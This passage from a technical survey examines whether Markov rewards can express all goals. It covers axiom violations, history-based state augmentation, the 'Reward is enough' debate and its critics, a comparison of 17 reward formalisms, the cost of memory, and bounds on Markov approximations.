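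The variance penalty is a harder case than Bowling and colleagues suggest. Their remedy, a larger state, makes the desired policy optimal but can't reproduce the whole ranking, because the penalty breaks independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a guaranteed return of 2 is better than a guaranteed return of 1, but a coin toss between 2 and 1 is worse than a guaranteed 1.

Unpredictability and fair chances also break independence, because both require a coin toss to be better than either of the options it mixes.

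Limits on average totals break continuity as well as independence. Take a first gamble that earns 0.5 and only just meets the safety limit, a second that earns nothing and only just meets it, and a third that breaks it. Adding even a tiny chance of the third gamble to the first breaks the limit, so no mixture of the two ties with the second. (The paper's own third gamble actually meets the limit, but going left twice, from the same example, makes the argument work.)

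Bowling and colleagues add that such limits break a condition that is harder to reject than independence, namely that the best way to continue after an event doesn't change when the event goes from possible to certain. Under a limit on the average, an agent may plan to act unsafely if a coin lands heads, because safe behaviour on tails would make up for it. Once the coin has landed heads, the same plan breaks the limit. Machina defends the parent with one doughnut by arguing that risks people have already borne still count, which contradicts this condition. His defence is more convincing for the doughnut, where Bob really had a chance, than for safety, where people hurt in an accident gain nothing from the chance that it might not have happened.

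None of the examples breaks the completeness assumption, though it is also open to doubt. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared, and the economist Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962.

### Does a larger state rescue the hypothesis?

Defenders of the hypothesis have a short reply to every case that breaks only γ-indifference. If a history has a utility, the designer can pay the agent the change in utility at each step:

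r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is everything so far and t is the latest step, which now comes at the end. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. Suppose a round trip by the van is worth 1 if it uses both roads and 0 otherwise. Taking the hill road home then earns 1 if the van went out by the coast road and 0 if it went out by the hill road. Augmenting the state with the outbound road makes this reward Markov.

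Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove a related result for goals that depend only on the start and end states, as in chess but not in gymnastics. The utility is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is some function of the state, s is the start state and s′ is the end state. If the state contains the entire history, any utility has this form, because the end state includes everything that happened.

Bowling and colleagues agree that with such rewards the hypothesis follows "trivially" from the first four axioms. But they point out that the construction generally requires remembering the whole history, which a limited agent, or a limited observer who supplies the rewards, may not be able to do.

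Pitis describes a construction that determines exactly how much memory a preference needs. It groups histories together if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of all future policies. Each group becomes one state of a larger process, in which preferences no longer depend on the past. The van at South needs two groups, one for each road out. A robot that owes an unlimited number of favours needs infinitely many. Pitis notes that the number of groups can be infinite even when the original world has finitely many states.

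Critics can also point out that the first four axioms still apply. Rewards for whole histories still give an expected utility, so no amount of memory can reproduce a limit on averages, a strict priority, a unique preference for randomness or a preference cycle. With an unrestricted state, the reward hypothesis holds for exactly the preferences that expected utility theory allows. This defense makes the hypothesis nearly equivalent to that theory, so the concept of reward adds little.

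The difficulty also shifts to choosing the state. To use the construction, the designer has to know u for every history, so she must already have ranked everything that could happen. If she uses a smaller state, she has to know which past events matter. Bowling and colleagues partly address this by letting the designer observe more than the agent does, including the state of a finite machine that tracks past events. A reward can then be Markov for the designer even if the agent lacks the information it needs to act on it, as with the grid robot that couldn't observe its first direction.

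### "Reward is enough" and its critics

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim, although Sutton is a co-author. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to mislead thieves. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness may need language to predict the next mess. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, discovered new openings without a separate reward for them.

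The reward hypothesis is that rewards can express every goal. Silver and colleagues make a different claim in "Reward is Enough", about which abilities arise from pursuing a single goal, and a footnote in the paper distinguishes the two. The cases in the table therefore don't refute their claim. An agent could become highly intelligent by pursuing a goal that a Markov reward can express, even if no such reward can express "keep your promises".

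Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which shows that a Markov reward on given states cannot represent most attitudes to risk. The theorem does not cover the general set-up in Silver and colleagues' paper, where everything the environment sends the agent, including the reward, can depend on the whole history.

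In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward can produce intelligence but object to representing reward as a single number. They argue for vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. Their arguments vary in strength.

First, weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose one policy gives Alice 10 doughnuts and Bob none, a second gives Bob 10 and Alice none, and a third gives them 4 each. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two policies scores at least 5 and the equal policy scores 4, so no weights make the equal policy best. A scalar reward can still do so if it depends on the history. For example, a reward given at the end and equal to the smaller of the two totals is 4 for the equal policy and 0 for the others.

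Their second example is lexicographic ordering, where one objective has strict priority over another. A scalar reward does fail here, because such an ordering breaks continuity. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's (2022) result that vector Markov rewards can express strictly more than scalar ones, and note that the preferences that only vector rewards can express break at least one of their axioms. The disagreement is therefore about whether a reasonable goal has to satisfy continuity. The self-driving car that never leaves the garage is a reason to think it should, at least when no option is completely safe.

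Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but animals have separate drives for food, water, company and sex. Even salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors in the blood. Animals must respond to pain immediately but can wait to eat, and Vamplew and colleagues conclude that one signal couldn't combine pain and hunger. This is good evidence that animals evolved several signals, but weaker evidence that a single signal could not produce the same behaviour. Pitis's later work on conflicting discount factors shows how a scalar reward with changing weights can combine aims on different time scales.

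Their final objection is that even if a scalar reward could produce artificial general intelligence, the approach would be undesirable because it risks unsafe or unethical behaviour. This objection is about how people should build such systems, so it could be right even if every goal had a scalar representation.

### Rewards as a notation

Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a string of letters means nothing outside a language. They take a reward's meaning to be a preference over policies, so two rewards mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way.

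The meaning of the rewards also depends on the rule for combining them, so choosing the numbers alone doesn't specify a preference. For example, the sequence 1, 1, 1, 3 has a higher sum than 2, −1, 0, 4 (6 against 5) but a lower maximum (3 against 4).

Different notations can also guide an agent to the same behaviour. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might add a daily bonus for beating yesterday's time. If there is no penalty for slower times, the best plan is to slow down and speed up again forever. If the penalty for slowing down equals the bonus for improving, the two cancel over any such cycle and the best behaviour stays the same as without them. Abel and Ho take this example from work on reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn.

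If a person's utility is a fixed weighted sum of two objectives, a vector reward and a scalar reward express the same preference. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that sees both objectives can learn about each and adapt almost at once if the weights change, which an agent that sees only the total can't do. The vector is therefore the more useful notation, even though it expresses nothing new about the current goal.

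Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should begin with rewards, as reinforcement learning mostly has, or with preferences. Beginning with preferences has a practical advantage for a designer, because she can ask whether she would rank the same two futures differently after two different pasts. If she would, she knows before any training that the state is missing something.

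## What the alternatives can express and what they cost

A designer whose preference doesn't fit a Markov reward can state it in many other ways. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways to state a preference, which they call formalisms, including Markov rewards, reward machines, temporal logic and average reward. Some of the 17 are abstract, such as giving every possible history an arbitrary score.

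The paper compares formalisms by the policy orderings they can produce, which is the stronger of the two standards for expressing a preference. An environment fixes the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting states. Formalism X is at least as expressive as Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ordering of the stationary policies that Y can. So X can't replace Y if there is even one environment where Y can produce an ordering that X can't. The paper settles this comparison for all 289 ordered pairs of the 17 formalisms.

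The results form a diagram with arrows from more expressive formalisms to less expressive ones. Some formalisms are equivalent and share a position, so there are 11 positions in total. In the table, each formalism can express everything listed in the last column of its row, and everything those formalisms can express.

| Formalism | What the designer specifies | Can also express |
| --- | --- | --- |
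| Policy orderings | a ranking of all policies, written out | everything below |
| Policy scores | any number for each policy | visit-count scores |
| Visit-count orderings | any ranking of the discounted counts m | visit-count scores |
| Visit-count scores | any function of m | history scores, regularised rewards, nonlinear returns |
| History scores | any number for each history, averaged over chance | reward machines, temporal logic, average reward |
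| Regularised rewards | a Markov reward plus a term for how the policy spreads its choices | Markov rewards |
| Nonlinear returns | any function of the expected return | Markov rewards |
| Reward machines | an automaton that gives rewards | Markov rewards |
| Temporal logic | a formula about histories | – |
| Average reward | a reward for each step, without discounting | – |
| Markov rewards | a reward for each step and a fixed γ below 1 | – |

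The diagram divides near the top because policy scores and visit-count orderings can each express preferences that the other can't. Only a policy score can separate two policies that differ just in a state the agent never reaches, since they have the same visit counts. But no policy score can give one expected return strict priority over another, as a visit-count ordering can. Each value of the more important return would need its own interval of scores, and a continuous range has more values than there are non-overlapping intervals.

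### Average reward against discounted reward

Average reward and discounted Markov reward can each express something the other can't. Suppose a robot guards a room, and the door locks behind it if it leaves. Let α be its probability of leaving at each step. If α is above zero, however small, the robot is certain to leave eventually. The table gives its score if it earns a reward of 1 for each step it starts in the room.

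| α | Average reward | Discounted return at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 91.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Average reward ranks never leaving first and all other policies equally. No Markov reward with γ below 1 can produce this ranking. Early steps dominate a discounted return, and as α approaches zero, the robot's behaviour in those steps approaches that of a robot that never leaves. Its return must therefore approach the return of never leaving. If all policies with α above zero have the same return, never leaving must have that return too, so it cannot be strictly preferred. The same argument applies to reward machines, which also discount.

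Discounted reward can also express some preferences that average reward cannot. Suppose the robot takes either a clean road or a muddy one to its post and then stays there forever. A reward of 1 for taking the clean road makes that policy better under discounting, but both policies have the same average reward because a one-time reward doesn't change the long-run average.

A formalism can express an ordering that isn't sensible. An owner would probably prefer a robot that leaves after a thousand steps on average to one that leaves immediately, so the discounted ranking is better for that owner.

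### No formalism wins

According to Subramani and colleagues, regularised rewards, nonlinear returns, reward machines, temporal logic and average reward can each express tasks that the other four can't. The proofs compare them in pairs, often with different examples. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a history, so in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies in strict order, while a reward machine can. A nonlinear return can require a 50% chance of some outcome and give no credit for a higher one, but a reward machine can't, because any reward that makes the outcome worth pursuing makes a 60% chance better than 50%.

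A nonlinear return can express the requirement that a van use different roads out and back, but a regularised reward cannot, because its extra term only adds a fixed amount to each choice of road. For example, the van could receive a reward of 1 for taking the coast road from North or the hill road from South, and −1 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the two acceptable policies then return 10 and −10, and the other two return 0.53 and −0.53. Taking the absolute value of the return ranks both acceptable policies above the other two.

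But a van that tosses a coin once to choose between the two acceptable plans has an expected return of 0, the lowest score of all, although it always comes back by a different road. The comparison excludes this van because it has to remember the toss.

The formalisms near the top of the diagram can express almost anything, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is tractable to optimise in general. They didn't study tractability, but two of their equivalences show how unrealistic the requirements can be. In the first, a function of a single discounted return can express any history score, because the return encodes the whole history. For example, if there are only two kinds of step, worth 0 and 1, and γ = 0.1, the digits of a return such as 1.011 record every step. A computer that stores 16 digits can record only about 16 steps this way. The second equivalence needs a separate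 reward function for every possible transition, which means 1,200 of them in a world with 20 states and three actions.

### What the ranking misses about memory

The comparison's main limit is that it covers only policies based on the current state alone. Subramani and colleagues chose these because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them, but the choice puts methods that add memory at a disadvantage.

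Two stationary policies with the same visit counts m also give the same probability to every history, so visit-count scores can express everything that reward machines can. Neither claim holds for policies with memory. The parent who tosses a coin for each doughnut and the parent who tosses once and then alternates have the same counts but produce histories with different probabilities. A reward machine can score the second parent higher, but no function of m can. All the failures in the diagram carry over to policies with memory, but some of the successes don't.

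The low position of reward machines in the diagram is therefore weak evidence against them. If the state includes the whole history and the last step is known, even a Markov reward can express any scoring of histories, which moves the standard objective up to the middle of the diagram.

Moving beyond history scores has theoretical drawbacks as well as computational ones. When only finitely many histories are possible, any ranking of gambles over them that history scores can't express must violate independence or continuity. Subramani and colleagues accept that one could reasonably doubt whether more expressive objectives add much. They also assume a fixed discount factor and leave discounts that vary by step to later work.

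### What the repairs cost

The table compares the repairs from the earlier sections.

| What the designer adds | Which case it serves | What grows | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flag or reward machine with k states | same direction, promises | k times as many states | Q-learning converges to the best policy |
| Each person's total so far | fair shares | up to (T + 1)ⁿ combinations for n people and T single units | learning with a table converges |
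| A changing weight for each aim | work and play | one number per aim | consistent plans, once the designer picks a combined discount factor |
| A stock of reward so far | thresholds, tail risk | one number, plus a distribution of returns | optimal for most of the objectives, with gaps in endless tasks |
| Average reward | goals without a deadline | no extra states | convergent algorithms exist, but one-off events don't count |
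| An automaton for a temporal-logic formula | reaching, avoiding, revisiting | states multiplied by automaton states | correct in the limit, but no sample size fixed in advance |
| A penalty for lost options | keeping a way back | reachability between all pairs of states | none, only tests in small worlds and one game |
| Rewards that change during training | varied behaviour | one learning problem per round | the average policy approaches the optimum |
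| Comparisons instead of rewards | cyclic majorities | a margin for each pair of state-action pairs | a linear program finds the optimum if all policies settle into the same states |

The first four repairs enlarge the state by an amount that depends on how much of the past the agent has to keep. In the earlier world with 20 states and three actions, an exact record of the last H steps has up to 60ᴴ possible values. Combined with the current state, that gives up to 1,200 combinations for H = 1, 4.3 million for H = 3 and about 10¹⁹ for H = 10. If the designer has two aims, storing one number per aim, rounded to 100 levels, gives 20 × 100² = 200,000 combinations however long the agent runs.

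A record of ten steps fits into 60 bits, slightly less than two ordinary 32-bit numbers need. The two numbers are still easier for an agent to use because it can round them. Weights of 0.50 and 0.51 nearly always call for the same action, while two histories that differ in a single step may call for opposite ones. But a small summary has to keep the information the agent needs. Two weights can't show whether a robot made a promise, and a record of ten steps loses a promise made eleven steps ago, but a single flag can keep track of it.

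*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* shows that a policy can replace the full history with a summary and still do just as well for the principal. Its promise-tracking policies do this and are compact, whereas a general history-dependent policy takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Most learning guarantees assume that values are stored in a table. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) notes that Q-learning may not converge even with a linear approximation. Dividing the states into finitely many cells restores a convergence guarantee under suitable conditions, but the number of cells can become impractically large.

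### Learning what to remember

If nobody knows which summary to keep, the agent can try to learn one. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train the memory and the actions together. At each step the agent updates its memory state from the previous memory state, its last action and the new observation. It then chooses an action using only the memory state. After each episode, the algorithm changes the parameters θ in the direction

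Σ (rewards from step t onwards) × ∇ log π(memoryₜ, actionₜ | memoryₜ₋₁, actionₜ₋₁, observationₜ)

where π is the probability of the update and action together, and ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. Memory updates that come before high rewards become more likely, just as actions do. Earlier methods instead trained the memory to predict future observations, which may require it to store details that have no bearing on reward.

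Kar and colleagues prove that, over K episodes of H steps each, the average squared slope of the objective is at most proportional to H^3.5/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. If episodes are twice as long, the agent needs 128 times as many to keep the same bound.

The slope can be zero at a policy that isn't the best one. If an agent's actions ignore its memory and the memory contains nothing useful, improving the records or starting to use them brings no extra reward unless both happen together, so the agent can stay stuck without a working memory even though one would improve its results. Kar and colleagues leave convergence to the best policy for later work.

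They tested the algorithm on two mazes, a medical treatment problem, a machine with hidden wear, and a balancing pole whose position the agent can't see. On all five tasks, over ten runs of a million steps each, it did better than two methods that learn by prediction. They also compared the best result from each run. This favours an algorithm whose results fluctuate, as this one's did in the mazes, but its average learning curves were better too. All five tasks require the agent to infer something hidden about the world, and none tests whether it can learn to remember a promise or whose turn it is.

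A memory in the form of a reward machine is easier to inspect. The method in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) learns one through experiments, but assumes that the agent already knows how the world works. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, find one with an integer linear program, without needing a designer to list the relevant events.

Learning from records is harder. An earlier guarantee assumes that data from the policy that produced the records is enough to distinguish the candidate models. Murjani and Patel found that this assumption failed in three of their four test environments, and that adding the experiment their algorithm identified made it hold in all three. In one example, the policy reaches every memory state of the true model but always waits, so it never takes the action that would reveal what the memory is for.

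Even with enough data, the agent has to compute a good policy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) shows that an agent can explore without any reward and collect enough data for every history-dependent reward. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the number of observations, the number of actions and the length of an episode. However, the result assumes a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy for whichever reward the designer chooses. Finding that policy may be the hardest part when the reward is an arbitrary function of the history.

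### How much a Markov approximation loses

A designer may keep a Markov reward and accept some error, but there seems to be no general bound on how much she loses. Skalse and Abate left the question open in 2024, and the closest results cover special cases.

A prescribed-action reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal, so if training finds the optimum, the agent loses only what memory and randomness would have added. That loss can be substantial. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that make several attempts and keep the best score. Suppose a safe attempt scores ½ with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, and a risky attempt scores 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. With two attempts, the best fixed plan is safe then risky, for an expected score of 0.588. An agent that starts with the safe attempt, then makes the risky one if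 the first scores ½ and repeats the safe one if it scores 0, gets 0.608. The difference is small here, but the paper proves that in some problems the best adaptive plan outscores the best fixed plan by a fixed factor.

The error from an imperfect memory can also be bounded. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) compares predictions based on a summary of the history with predictions based on the full history. If their probabilities for the next observation never differ by more than δ in total, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its inequalities imply that the Q-values are off by at most δ/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1, and the largest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is useless because it equals the largest possible return, 100. The derivation also assumes that the reward depends only on the summary, the action and the next observation,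 so it doesn't cover a summary that omits a promise the reward depends on.

Objectives with diminishing returns, where a step adds less value the more the agent already has, are closer to the designer's question. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, in general, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. If the value of a step can shrink by at most a fraction c, called the curvature, the paper obtains a guarantee of 1 − c times the best value.

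A simple argument gives the same fraction for a Markov reward. Suppose a step that is worth r on its own always adds between (1 − c)r and r to the value of a history. Let U be the history's true value and G the undiscounted sum of the r's, so that (1 − c)G ≤ U ≤ G. The policy with the highest expected G then has an expected U of at least 1 − c times the best possible. For two doughnuts with square-root utility, a child's second doughnut adds 41% as much value as the first, so the policy is guaranteed at least 41% of the best possible value. In the actual worst case, one child gets both doughnuts, and the value is 1.41 out of a possible 2, or 71%.

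For the van, the hill road home is worth 1 or 0 depending on the road out, so c is 1 and the guarantee is zero. The bound does not apply to the robot that may have made a promise, because carrying the parcel is right after one history and wrong after another. An additive reward can be a reasonable approximation when the past changes only how much an act is worth, but this argument gives no guarantee when the past determines whether the act is good at all.
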